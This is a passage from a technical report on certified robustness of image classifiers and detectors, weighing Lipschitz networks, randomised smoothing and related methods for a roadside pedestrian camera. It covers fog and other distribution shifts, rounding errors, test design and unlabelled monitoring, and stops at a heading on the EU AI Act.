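The claim holds for width, where each doubling of the parameters added 1.6 to 2.0 points. For depth, the gains shrank and then stopped. The depth results are less certain than they look, because the network with 128 layers and a width of 2,048 scores 26.8% there but 28.9% in a third comparison. Hu and colleagues don't explain the difference, which is larger than the gain from 1 to 2 billion parameters. Repeated training runs would show how much of these small gains is chance.

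Larger models also need enough training data. On CIFAR-10, quadrupling LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at the smallest radius but lowered it from 45.9% to 43.3% at the largest, 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images added, a 512-million-parameter version had higher certified accuracy than the 256-million-parameter one at every radius.

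At a constant gain of 1.3 points per doubling of model size, raising certified accuracy at ε = 1 from 22.4% to 34.6% would take more than nine further doublings, to over a trillion parameters. In Lin and colleagues' tests, ordinary smoothing already reaches 34.6% with a ViT-B/16 transformer of about 86 million parameters. It also certifies 52.7% at a radius of 0.25, while LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at the smaller radius of 36/255. UCAN, a variant of smoothing that uses uneven noise, scored highest among the sampling methods Lin and colleagues compared, with 50.1% at a radius of 1.

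Smoothing therefore certifies more images with a much smaller network, and it uses the same network for both radii. But it took about two minutes per image, while LipNeXt needs only one run. The comparison would look different with equal computing time. A 2-billion-parameter network has about 25 times as many parameters as the transformer. If smoothing used only 25 noisy copies of each image and the network gave every copy the same label, the largest radius it could certify with σ at 0.5 would be about 0.35.

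### Does Laplace-Bridged Smoothing keep the guarantee?

Lin and colleagues' method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS), replaces the thousands of noisy runs with a calculation based on one run. It treats the network as linear near the image, so random noise in the pixels becomes noise in the class scores with a known mean and spread. It also adds some uncertainty about the weights of the last layer. A formula called the Laplace bridge then approximates the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. LBS draws 100,000 samples from this distribution, counts how often the top class wins, and puts the resulting lower bound on its probability into the usual formula for the radius.

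Drawing these samples takes very little time because it doesn't involve the network. The table shows the time per CIFAR-10 image on two small computers.

| Device and network | Ordinary smoothing | LBS | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano, ResNet-110 | 91.8 s | 2.8 s | 33× |
| Jetson Orin Nano, SqueezeNet | 33.3 s | 1.2 s | 28× |
| Raspberry Pi 4, SqueezeNet | 690.9 s | 1.4 s | 494× |
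| Raspberry Pi 4, ShuffleNet | 240.2 s | 0.9 s | 267× |

Lin and colleagues say that LBS preserves formal guarantees, but their argument doesn't support this. The confidence bound accounts for the limited number of Dirichlet samples, but not for the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the real network's votes. Drawing more samples therefore only gives a more precise estimate of what may be the wrong probability. Their main theorem bounds the error from going from normally distributed scores to the Dirichlet distribution, but only when the scores vary little. It does not bound the error from treating the network as linear, and LBS does not reduce the certified radius to account for either error.

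The linear step can fail badly. Suppose an image consists of a single number u, whose value is 0, and the model outputs "pedestrian" whenever 1 − 25u² is positive. The output changes once u moves more than 0.2 from 0, but the curve is flat at u = 0, so a linear approximation predicts that noise will never change it. With σ at 0.5, only 31% of noisy copies stay within 0.2, so ordinary smoothing would return the other answer. LBS could certify "pedestrian" at a large radius even though an adversarial example lies just over 0.2 away.

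The published results suggest that this is a real problem. With a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise and σ at 0.5, ordinary smoothing certified a majority for the correct class on 8.4% of images, while the reported figure for LBS was 85.4%. A radius of 1 requires the top class to win on at least 97.7% of noisy copies. LBS reportedly met this requirement for the correct class on 75.2% of images, and ordinary smoothing on none. Ordinary smoothing counts the network's actual predictions on noisy copies, so LBS probably greatly overestimates how stable those predictions are. Lin and colleagues instead present the difference as an advantage of LBS. LBS also scored slightly worse when the network had trained on noise, although such training makes a network's predictions more stable.

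The radius formula also doesn't support the claim that LBS certifies its own prediction rule rather than the noisy vote. It compares one fixed function's votes on two overlapping sets of noisy copies, one made from the original image and one from the altered image. LBS makes a new linear approximation for every image, so the original and altered images aren't classified by the same function.

An LBS radius is therefore best read as an estimate of sensitivity, not as a certificate. One successful attack within the claimed radius would disprove the certificate for that image, but Lin and colleagues do not report testing their networks this way.

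Slower methods can be sped up without losing the guarantee. Ordinary smoothing, for example, remains valid with fewer copies. At the speed Lin and colleagues measured for SqueezeNet on the Raspberry Pi, 100 copies would take about 0.7 seconds, half as long as LBS. With σ at 0.25, those copies could certify a radius of up to 0.38. The network would need to have been trained on noisy images. Betting CS, another method in their comparison, uses more efficient confidence bounds, which cut the time per ImageNet photograph from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds with almost the same certified accuracy.

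### Certificates for segmentation and object detection

A roadside camera has to find people, not just name the main object in a picture. Segmentation models do this by labelling every pixel. Smoothing these models is difficult because each pixel needs its own vote. A 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image needs about a million votes, so a 0.1% risk of error in each could produce about 1,000 false certificates. SegCertify, the main smoothing method for segmentation, corrects for this and gives no answer for pixels where the vote is too close.

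Massena and colleagues use a Lipschitz-bounded version of DeepLabV3, a convolutional segmentation network. Each pixel has its own certified radius, again its margin divided by √2·L. An attacker who wants to change several pixels has to share the allowance between them. If Rₖ is the radius of the k-th weakest pixel, a change with norm ε can alter at most

$$N(\varepsilon)=\max\Big\{n:\;\sum_{k=1}^{n}R_k^2\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}$$

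pixels. If every pixel had a radius of 0.01, for example, an attacker with ε = 0.1 could change at most 100 of them. The calculation only requires sorting the pixels by radius and adding up the squares. It is cautious, because it assumes that the attacker can produce any combination of output changes within the limit, and many combinations are probably impossible.

The next table compares the two methods on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes photographed from cars. Massena and colleagues count pixels without an answer as errors.

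| Method | Certified pixels, ε = 0.1 | Certified pixels, ε = 0.17 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-bounded DeepLabV3 | 81.8% | 77.3% | 0.1 s |
| SegCertify, 60 noisy copies | 53.5% | 38.9% | 60 s |
| SegCertify, 80 or 120 noisy copies | 83.1% | 84.8% | 62–63 s |

Smoothing beats the Lipschitz network when it uses 80 copies at the smaller ε and 120 at the larger, but it takes about 600 times as long. Computing statistics for each pixel takes most of that time, so the extra copies add little to it. Massena and colleagues tested smoothing on only 100 images because it was so slow. Their own network processes about ten images per second on an A100, which is too slow to keep up with a camera recording 30 frames per second. They acknowledge that smoothing with many copies or with diffusion models remains more accurate.

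A high share of certified pixels can be misleading. If a pedestrian covers 1% of the image, a network can certify 81.8% of the pixels without certifying any on the pedestrian. The method also works on a chosen group of pixels, which is more useful here. Massena and colleagues apply it to polyps, small growths that doctors look for with a camera inside the bowel. They could guarantee only that the network would miss at most 61.2% of polyp pixels under an attack with ε = 0.1, and at most 87.1% with ε = 0.3. These limits are too high to reassure a doctor, although actual attacks may do less damage.

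They also report that an attacker would need a perturbation of at least 0.56 on average to make the network miss 85% of a polyp. A few very stable images can raise this average while others remain easy to attack, so an operator should also look at the weakest images, even though the average sounds better than the previous figures.

The system can't calculate its certified accuracy during operation because the correct labels are unknown. It can still calculate how many pixels in a region could change from their current label under a small perturbation. The roadside computer could use this to check whether such a perturbation could make the model miss a pedestrian it currently detects, but the check would not help with a pedestrian the model had already missed.

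For object detectors, which return boxes, researchers have proposed certificates based on verification and on smoothing. Massena and colleagues cite one of each, from 2024 and 2020. The smoothing method treats the coordinates of a box as numbers and takes their median over many noisy copies. The same argument about moving a cloud of copies then gives a range. If the attacker's change has norm ‖δ‖₂, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original values:

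$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\left(\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

When σ and the attack norm are both 0.25, these are about the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the left edge of a pedestrian's box is at 302 pixels at the lower percentile and 310 at the upper, no attack within that norm can move the median edge outside those limits. The number of boxes can differ from one noisy copy to the next, so the system must also work out which boxes belong to the same person. A box that disappears from many copies is harder to handle than one that moves slightly.

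### Larger images and smaller devices

Using an ℓ2 certificate to guarantee robustness to pixel-wise changes is much harder for high-resolution images. Changing each of an image's d colour values by ε gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees robustness to changes in every value only up to R/√d each.

To cover the usual pixel-wise bounds, a certificate needs an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255) and 6.1 on ImageNet (ε = 4/255). If the classifier gives 100,000 noisy copies of an image the same label, smoothing certifies a radius of 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. So σ would have to be at least 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on ImageNet. Because pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with a σ of 1.6 would hide almost every detail of the photograph.

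More pixels help a network average out noise. If an image doubles in width and height, averaging blocks of four pixels halves the noise, so the network might tolerate twice the σ and certify twice the ℓ2 radius. But √d also doubles, so the pixel-wise guarantee does not change. A 2020 paper by Blum, Dick and colleagues argued that smoothing with any kind of noise may be unable to certify useful pixel-wise bounds on high-dimensional images, and Lin and colleagues accept small pixel-wise radii as a theoretical limit. The same conversion applies to any Lipschitz network with an ℓ2 certificate, so even LipNeXt's larger radius of 1 covers pixel-wise changes of less than one brightness level on ImageNet.

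Memory and speed also limit which models small devices can run. At two bytes per parameter, the largest LipNeXt needs about 4.3 GB for its parameters alone, more than the total memory of the Raspberry Pi in Lin and colleagues' tests. It would fit on their Jetson, which has 7.4 GB, but would probably run slowly because it applies its matrices at every position in a grid covering the image. With a 14 by 14 grid, this would take about 400 billion multiplications per image.

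Smoothing has the opposite problem, since a small network fits easily but has to run many times. A camera that delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds leaves time for three runs of a 10-millisecond network. Even if all three runs agreed, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence would be 0.1, too low to certify anything. At least ten runs must agree before the bound passes one half, which certification requires.

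At ε = 36/255, an operator may not need a very large network, because extra training images can partly replace size. BRONet certifies 40.7% of ImageNet photographs with 86 million parameters, or about 170 MB at two bytes each. It uses more complicated convolutions, however, so its speed on the device would need testing. At ε = 1, the small LiResNet certifies only 14.2%, compared with 22.4% for the largest LipNeXt. Running the large network on a central server would avoid the device's memory limit, but the junction would then depend on its connection to the server to get answers and certificates in time.

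## What does a certificate still guarantee when the data change?

A certificate computed on a foggy image is as valid as one computed on a clear image. However, the model may classify and certify far fewer images correctly in fog than it did in the operator's tests. In one set of experiments, fog and similar corruptions cut the average certified radius by up to 56%. Some methods give guarantees about the shift itself, but only for kinds of shift modelled in advance. There is rarely a way to check that a deployed camera's shift is one of them.

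### Stable answers and correct answers

The proof behind a certificate depends only on the model and the image, so it holds for foggy images as well as clear ones. Certified robust accuracy is an average over many images, so a high value on clear images (P) does not imply a high value on foggy ones (Q).

A certificate on a foggy frame still guarantees that an attacker who changed the frame by less than its certified radius did not change the model's answer. The fog itself may have made that answer wrong, though, and the certificate doesn't rule that out.

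Suppose the roadside camera certifies 60 of every 100 answers in clear weather, and 57 of those are correct. In fog it certifies 50, and 30 of those are correct. The device can count its certificates, so the operator would notice the drop from 60 to 50. But without labels, they couldn't tell that certified accuracy had fallen from 57% to 30%, or that certified wrong answers had risen from 3 to 20 per 100.

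### How far a radius of 1 reaches

The table gives the ℓ2 norms of some simple changes to a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values between 0 and 1.

| Change to the photograph | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|
| Every value moves by 0.66 of one brightness level out of 255 | 1 |
| One black pixel turns white | 1.73 |
| Light haze moves every value by 0.04 | 16 |
| Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 | 31 |
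| A patch of 50 by 50 pixels moves every value inside it by 0.5 | 43 |

A radius of 1 around a clear image doesn't cover one pixel turning from black to white, let alone fog or a printed jacket.

Randomised smoothing can seem to contradict this, because it adds a lot of noise to images before classifying them. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 127/255, or about 0.5. They point out that the noise is much larger than the changes covered by the guarantee. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a norm of about 194 on one of these photographs.

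The certified radius is much smaller than the noise's typical total length of 194 because random noise spreads over all 150,528 dimensions. Along any single direction, the noise typically moves the image by only about 0.5. An attacker puts the whole change into the most harmful direction, so the certified radius is comparable to 0.5. A smoothed model may well be accurate on noisy photographs, but the operator has to measure that accuracy because the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

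### Certificates against patches

A patch certificate applies to an attacker who can change pixels by any amount, but only within a patch of the image. One way to get such a certificate is to cover parts of the image with a set of masks, chosen so that at least one mask completely hides the patch wherever it is.

The system runs the model once with each mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. If they disagree, it takes each minority answer, keeps the mask that produced it and adds every other mask in turn. It returns the minority answer if no second mask changes it. If no minority answer passes, it returns the majority answer.

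This defense works for any image that the model classifies correctly under each mask alone and under every pair of masks. One mask hides the patch, so the first-round answer under that mask is correct. If that answer is in the minority, it always passes the second round. A wrong minority answer can't pass, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct answer.

The method requires many runs of the network. Checking whether a test image qualifies with 36 masks takes 666 runs, one for each mask and each of the 630 pairs, or nearly seven seconds if a run takes 10 milliseconds. During operation, the system needs 36 runs when all the answers agree and more when they disagree. Even 36 runs take 0.36 seconds, about 11 times the interval between frames at 30 frames per second.

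Certified accuracy also can't exceed the model's accuracy under the worst pair of masks. This is a severe limit at the junction, because a mask large enough to hide the pattern on a jacket could hide most of a distant pedestrian. In fog, the visible parts would be harder to recognise. The proof also assumes only one patch, so it wouldn't cover two people wearing adversarial jackets.

### Certified accuracy on corrupted images and in new places

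*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) tested smoothed models on CIFAR-10 images with 15 types of corruption at five severity levels. It used three training methods: adding noise to the images; SmoothAdv, which also uses adversarial training; and MACER, which directly encourages larger certified radii. The score was the average certified radius, with wrong answers counted as zero.

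The loss in certified radius depended on how quickly the corruption varied across the image. Noise, which varies from pixel to pixel, did relatively little harm. Fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast change an image more gradually, and the average certified radius fell by as much as 54% from uncorrupted images to the most severe of these corruptions. Sun and colleagues report a largest fall of 56% when they include blur and similar corruptions.

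To check that the result wasn't specific to the 15 corruptions, Sun and colleagues added single wave patterns with an ℓ2 norm of 4 to the images. With slowly varying patterns, the average radius was below 0.3 for all three training methods. They then developed FourierMix, which randomly alters the wave components of training images. With a penalty for inconsistent predictions, it raised the average radius on shifted versions of CIFAR-10 by an average of 18% compared with other training methods. An operator who expects fog should therefore not rely on noise alone to train a smoothed model.

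A smaller average radius can mean that the model makes more mistakes, that its correct answers are less stable, or both. Figures in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) allow a rough separation of the two effects. The table compares three training methods at the lowest and highest severity, averaged over the corruption types. The last column divides the average radius by the share of correct answers.

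| Training method | Average radius | Correct answers | Average radius of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 0.392 → 0.298 | 68.6 → 59.6% | 0.57 → 0.50 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.490 → 0.404 | 68.1 → 58.6% | 0.72 → 0.69 |
| MACER | 0.457 → 0.364 | 73.5 → 63.5% | 0.62 → 0.57 |

Additional mistakes account for more than half of the loss with every method. The correct answers stay fairly stable, especially with SmoothAdv. These averages include noise and other corruptions that do less harm, so they probably understate the loss in fog.

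Alhamoud and colleagues found a much smaller loss when they certified models on domains left out of training. On PACS, the collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, the average certified radius against pixel changes fell by about 6%. However, they describe this as the average for correctly classified images. If they excluded misclassified images instead of counting their radii as zero, the figure omits the loss from additional mistakes and isn't comparable with Sun and colleagues' 56%.

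At an unseen hospital, the drop in certified accuracy was about four times as large as on PACS. Visual similarity didn't predict the size of the loss. Alhamoud and colleagues compared the PACS domains using FID, which measures how much a neural network's features differ between two collections of images, and found that the photographs differed most from the other domains. Yet when the photographs were the unseen domain, the models' average certified radius against small translations was larger than on the training domains. An operator therefore can't estimate the loss at a new junction from how different it looks, and needs to certify a sample of labelled images from there.

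### A bound for a shifted distribution

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) gives a guarantee for a model's accuracy on the shifted data as a whole. It measures the shift by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance within pairs that can be achieved by pairing the images in P with those in Q.

The model applies a random transformation to each image before classifying it. For colour shifts, the transformation multiplies the red, green and blue values by 2 to the power of three random numbers, then rescales the image so that its largest value is 1. The distance between two images is the size of the smallest set of three numbers that turns one into the other. If the random numbers have a standard deviation of σ and the Wasserstein distance is at most w, the model's accuracies on P and Q satisfy

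$$\lvert A(P)-A(Q)\rvert\le\psi(w),\qquad \psi(w)=\operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{w}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right).$$

The bound is possible because randomly transforming two images that differ slightly in colour produces overlapping sets of images. The model's chances of being right on the two therefore can't differ by more than the part that doesn't overlap. The function ψ limits that part for a single pair, given the distance between the two images. Because ψ is concave, its average over all the pairs is at most its value at the average distance, which gives the bound for the whole distribution.

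For a model that is 85% accurate on the original data, the guaranteed accuracy is 65% at a distance w of 0.5σ, 47% at σ and 17% at 2σ. If a camera fault raises all red values by 10%, the distance is at most about 0.14, so with σ at 0.5 the model's accuracy falls by at most 11 percentage points. In a 224 by 224 photograph with medium red values, the same fault has an ℓ2 norm of about 11, far larger than the radii in the previous section.

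Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10. Certifying a distribution with 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds, and the deployed model needs only one run per image. For colour shifts, one version guaranteed 87.1% accuracy however large the shift was. This version keeps one colour channel, chosen at random, and rescales it. Rescaling cancels any constant that multiplies the channel, so the shift can't affect the model's output.

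The bound also applies to attacks if the distance is the ℓ2 norm of the pixel changes. It then limits the attacker's average change over all images, not the change to each one, so the attacker can concentrate the changes on the most vulnerable images. At the junction, a guaranteed loss of at most 1% could still mean 1,080 wrong frames an hour, enough to miss one pedestrian for 36 seconds. An operator who must protect each pedestrian still needs certificates for individual images.

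### Verification against learned fog

No simple formula turns a clear photograph into a realistic foggy one, and Kumar and colleagues leave weather to future work. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use a generative model that has learned the change from examples. The generator G takes an image x and a list of numbers z, and produces a changed version of x. The set of changes is

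$$\mathcal S(x)=\{G(x,\mu(x)+z\,\sigma(x)):\lVert z\rVert\le\delta\},$$

where the functions μ and σ set the centre and scale of the variation for each image, and δ is a number that limits how far it can go. The verifier joins the generator to the classifier, treats them as one network and tries to prove that the answer is correct for every allowed z.

This is harder than ordinary verification because generators usually end in S-shaped functions, which the verifier has to approximate with straight lines. Wu and colleagues start with a coarse approximation. If the verifier finds a counterexample that exists only because of the approximation, they tighten the approximation around it and try again.

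They tested an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network on 100 images that it classified correctly, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. The table shows how many images they verified.

| Learned change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | Time per image at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 | 11 s |
| Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 | 19 s |
| Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 | 40 s |
| Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 | 256 s |

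Fog was the hardest of the four to verify. The verifier may have run out of time on the 89 failures at δ = 0.5, so they aren't necessarily mistakes by the classifier.

In a test on handwritten digits, training on changes produced by a generator increased the share of answers that could be verified. On slanted digits, 87% were verified at δ = 0.1, compared with 74% after PGD training and 62% after ordinary training. Invariant risk minimisation had almost the same accuracy on slanted digits as PGD training, but only 37% of its answers passed verification. Accuracy under a shift is therefore a poor substitute for verification.

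The guarantee covers only what the generator can produce. If the generator has never learned how headlights scatter in fog, a proof that relies on it won't cover that effect. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their networks are smaller than common ones such as ResNet. Smoothing can handle larger networks, but it didn't cover severe changes in an earlier test. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) smoothed over a learned set of CIFAR-10 corruptions and couldn't certify any image out to a radius that would include 75% of the corruptions.

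### Could the camera check its own shift?

To use Kumar and colleagues' bound, the operator needs to know w, the distance between the original data and the camera's current data. This distance is difficult to determine for three reasons.

Their distance is infinite between images with different labels, so the distance between two distributions is finite only if each label is equally common in both. If pedestrians appear in 20% of the original images but 10% at night, the distance is infinite even if nothing else has changed. The camera also receives no labels. It could pair images without them, but the resulting estimate may be smaller than the true distance and is never larger. The estimate can therefore show that a shift exceeds the bound, but not that the shift is within it.

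The distance between two images is also infinite when no allowed transformation can turn one into the other. Frames from different moments show different vehicles and people, which a colour shift can't change, so comparing yesterday's frames with today's gives no useful value of w.

Because part of a fixed camera's view never changes, the city could place a colour chart there and use it to measure the colour shift in each frame. If only colour had changed, the average of these measurements would give a usable upper limit on w. Fog would break that assumption because it affects distant objects more than near ones and hides detail that no colour correction can restore.

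Checking a shift against the learned fog model is no easier, because the system would need a clear image of the same scene, with the same people in it, and a z within the limit that reproduces the foggy frame. Even then, the proof wouldn't cover the slight difference between the generator's image and the real one.

Verification is therefore more useful before deployment, when the operator can choose the images and examine the failures. Wu and colleagues suggest inspecting each counterexample to see whether the classifier failed or the generator produced an unrealistic image. A classifier that fails on realistic fog needs more training, while an unrealistic image shows where the generator needs more data.

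### Can rounding invalidate a certificate?

The proofs behind certificates use exact numbers, but a device rounds its calculations. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference program for GloRo, a method for training and certifying Lipschitz-bounded networks. In one demonstration, the program certified a model as robust on 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius should have succeeded on fewer than 2% of the digits, but they succeeded on more.

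Calculating the Lipschitz constant can also cause errors. The common power method approaches a layer's true constant from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. If the estimate is 2% too low in each of 20 layers, their product is 33% too low and the radius is 50% too large. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the constant from above, such as Gram iteration, because stopping early then makes the radius too small, which leaves the certificate valid.

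Low-precision activations cause a different problem, because a tiny change in the input can push a value across a rounding threshold and make the output jump. A Lipschitz certificate can allow for this if the operator knows the largest possible rounding error. If rounding can move the list of class scores by at most e, measured in the ℓ2 norm, the radius becomes

$$R=\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2\,L}-\frac{2e}{L}.$$

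The error counts twice because it can affect both the received image and the altered one.

Suppose a network has ten layers, each with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and 1,000 activations between 0 and 6. With 8-bit activations, each value can be wrong by up to 0.012, so one layer can add an error of 0.37 and all ten can add 3.7. The correction subtracts 7.4 from the radius, which would invalidate every Lipschitz certificate described so far. With 16-bit activations, it subtracts only 0.03. Most rounding errors cancel out in practice, but a certificate has to cover the worst case. An operator who wants Lipschitz certificates on an edge device should therefore keep the activations at 16 bits or more.

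Randomised smoothing works better with quantisation because its proof makes almost no assumptions about the network. If the device counts the votes of the 8-bit network, the certificate covers the function that network computes, including its rounding. A certificate based on the full-precision network's votes does not apply to the compressed version. Even with votes from the 8-bit network, a small gap in the guarantee remains, because the device can only approximate Gaussian noise with numbers of limited precision.

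## How can attack and shift be tested together, and what does the law require?

An operator can test attack and shift together by attacking the finished system under each condition it is likely to operate in. Separate tests aren't enough because a model can work in fog alone and under attack alone but fail when the two are combined. None of the main legal texts and standards requires a combined test or sets a minimum score.

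### A test for the roadside camera

The test has to vary the conditions, the attack and the version of the model.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Clear day, fog, rain, night, dirty lens, a second junction |
| Attack | None, small pixel changes, a printed jacket, a false message from another device |
| Version | Full-precision model, compressed model, complete system on the device |

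The complete system includes everything that runs with the compressed model, such as the inference engine, the tracker and any filter or adaptation method. Crossing all the levels gives 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 combinations.

Suppose the complete system detects 95% of pedestrians on a clear day, 80% in fog and 60% on a clear day under attack. Fog alone lowers detection by 15 percentage points and the attack alone by 35, so if the losses simply added, the system would detect 45% in fog under attack. If it detects only 30%, the combination causes a further loss of 15 points that testing fog and the attack separately would have missed. Repeating the comparison with the full-precision model would show whether compression contributes to this extra loss.

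The order in which the tester adds fog and the attack also matters. Someone who tampers with the camera's output changes an image that already contains fog, so the tester should add fog first and then compute the pixel changes. A printed jacket is part of the scene, with fog between it and the camera, so the tester should add the jacket first and then the fog. Fog will fade the jacket's pattern, but the attacker can prepare for this by including fog among the random transformations used to design the pattern.

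### What RobustBench and AutoAttack standardise

RobustBench, the public ranking by Croce and colleagues, standardises how image classifiers are tested against small pixel changes. It fixes ε for each dataset, and its organisers run the attacks themselves instead of relying on the developers' scores. They use AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and one is a random search that needs no gradients.

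The two versions of PGD use different losses. The usual loss can become almost flat if a model multiplies all its class scores by a large number, which leaves the attack without a useful gradient. The other loss is a ratio of two gaps between scores, so multiplying the scores doesn't change it.

Each attack runs only on the images the earlier ones failed to break, so an image counts as robust only if it survives all four. Averaging success rates across attacks can be misleading, because if two attacks each break 40% of the images but never the same ones, an attacker who can use both breaks 80%. The roadside test should therefore count a pedestrian as missed if any allowed attack succeeds.

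RobustBench also publishes the lowest score any other attack has produced. For the top three CIFAR-10 models in its 2021 ranking, that score was at most 0.06 points below AutoAttack's.

RobustBench's reliability depends on restricting which models can enter. Croce and colleagues exclude models that generally have zero gradients, produce randomised outputs, or solve an optimisation problem for each image. These rules keep out defences that only hinder standard attacks, but they also exclude much of what might run at the junction, including some quantised models, randomised smoothing and many purifiers. RobustBench also ranks models on corrupted images, but that ranking doesn't include an attacker.

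AutoAttack also has no standard way to score a detector, which can miss a person, misplace a box or report a box where there is no object. For video, the score should cover a whole encounter, from when a pedestrian approaches the crossing until they leave it, because the tracker may fill in detections missed in a few frames. AutoAttack changes only images, so it can't test how a connected system handles false messages from another device.

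### Cutting the number of runs

The computation grows quickly with the number of test sets and model versions. OODRobustBench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, has 79 shifted test sets plus the original, so testing one model takes 80 attack runs and testing three versions takes 240. With 1,000 images per set and 100 attack steps per image, the 240 runs require 24 million forward-backward passes through the network, which take nearly three days at 10 milliseconds each. The tester can run the attacks on a larger computer and then replay the altered images on the roadside device. Replaying the 80,000 images for one version takes 40 minutes at 30 milliseconds each.

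Even 240 runs do not cover unfamiliar attacks under distribution shift, because Li and colleagues tried their six unfamiliar attacks only on the original images. Running those six and the familiar attack on all 80 test sets would take 560 runs per version, or 1,680 for three versions.

Testers can save time by testing each type of corruption at a single severity. This reduces the 80 runs to 20, or 60 for three versions, but no longer shows where performance starts to collapse. A model that works in moderate fog may fail in slightly thicker fog.

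Alternatively, the tester could skip the shifts for which robustness on the original data is a good predictor. The predictions are relatively poor for fog, low contrast and the three types of noise, so the tester could keep all five severities of each. With the four natural shifts and the original data, this makes 30 runs per version and 90 in total. However, an unusual model may collapse on one of the skipped shifts, just as the model trained with HAT collapsed under noise.

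The predictions may also be less reliable for compressed models. Li and colleagues used RobustBench's entry criteria, so their results don't show whether the same relationship holds when rounding removes the gradients.

For the junction, the best way to reduce testing is probably to test the complete system under all 24 combinations of conditions and attacks, but the other two versions only on a clear day and in fog. This takes 24 + 16 = 40 combinations instead of 72. If the complete system fails at night, the operator won't immediately know whether compression is responsible, but can run the missing tests to find out.

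### What 300 trials can show

Suppose the complete system detects the pedestrian in all 300 encounters of a test. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.99\%.$$

If no trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million would therefore take about 3 million trials without a failure. In 300 trials, a single failure raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

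The calculation requires independent trials. A camera running at 30 frames per second can record 300 frames of one pedestrian in ten seconds, which is closer to one trial than to 300. The tester needs different people, at different times and preferably on different days.

The trials must also represent the conditions in which the camera will work. If 30 of the 300 encounters are in fog, the bound for fog alone is about 9.5%, even with no failures. The operator can claim a 1% bound for fog only after about 300 encounters in fog with no failures.

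Testing many combinations weakens the result further. With 72 separate bounds at 95% confidence, several could be wrong by chance. To be 95% confident that all 72 hold at once, the tester can claim only that the failure rate is below about 2.4% for each combination that had no failures in 300 trials.

The bound does not cover an attacker who chooses the worst case. Suppose fog occurs in 5% of encounters, and the system misses 20% of pedestrians in fog and none at other times. Its average failure rate is 1%, but an attacker who waits for fog faces a system that fails 20% of the time even without an attack. Similarly, three hundred successful trials with one adversarial jacket give a bound for that jacket, not for a better one designed later.

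Comparing two versions takes fewer trials if both process the same images. Suppose each version is about 50% accurate under attack. With a separate sample of 1,000 images for each, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. If both process the same 1,000 images, and exactly one version is right on 5% of them, the margin is about 1.4 points. The tester should still attack each version separately, starting from the same images, because the most harmful changes to an image may differ between versions.

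### Monitoring without labels

After installation, the device can record the brightness, contrast and sharpness of its images, the number of pedestrians it detects, the model's confidence, and how often the camera and LiDAR disagree. None of these measurements needs labels. A change in them does not necessarily mean that the model has become worse. For example, the device could detect fewer pedestrians because of fog or a school holiday.

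These measurements also don't show how easily an attacker could change the model's answers. In Alhamoud and colleagues' experiment, changing them became much easier at the unseen hospital, although ordinary accuracy hardly fell.

The city could measure this weakness directly by attacking a sample of saved frames on a server and counting how many answers change. This doesn't need labels either, because the attack can try to change the model's original answer, whether or not it was correct. Every correct answer that survives the attack is unchanged, so the share of unchanged answers is an upper bound on robust accuracy under that attack. The bound may be much too high, since it also counts wrong answers that don't change. With 500 well-separated frames in each sample, a fall in the unchanged share from 60% to 50% would be too large to dismiss as chance.

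The operator should run a new attack test when conditions move outside the range already tested. If the foggiest test images kept 40% of the normal contrast and the camera now records 30%, the old results don't cover the new conditions. A new lens, camera position, inference engine or model should also trigger a test, even if ordinary accuracy hasn't changed. A newly published attack should trigger one too, because no measurement at the junction would reveal it. Seasonal changes are easier to plan for, because the operator can test for autumn fog in summer.

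A trigger that is too sensitive will waste time. If the system checks 20 measurements every day and each has a 1% false alarm rate, it will call for about 73 unnecessary tests a year. Requiring a change to persist would reduce that number but slow the response.

### The EU AI Act

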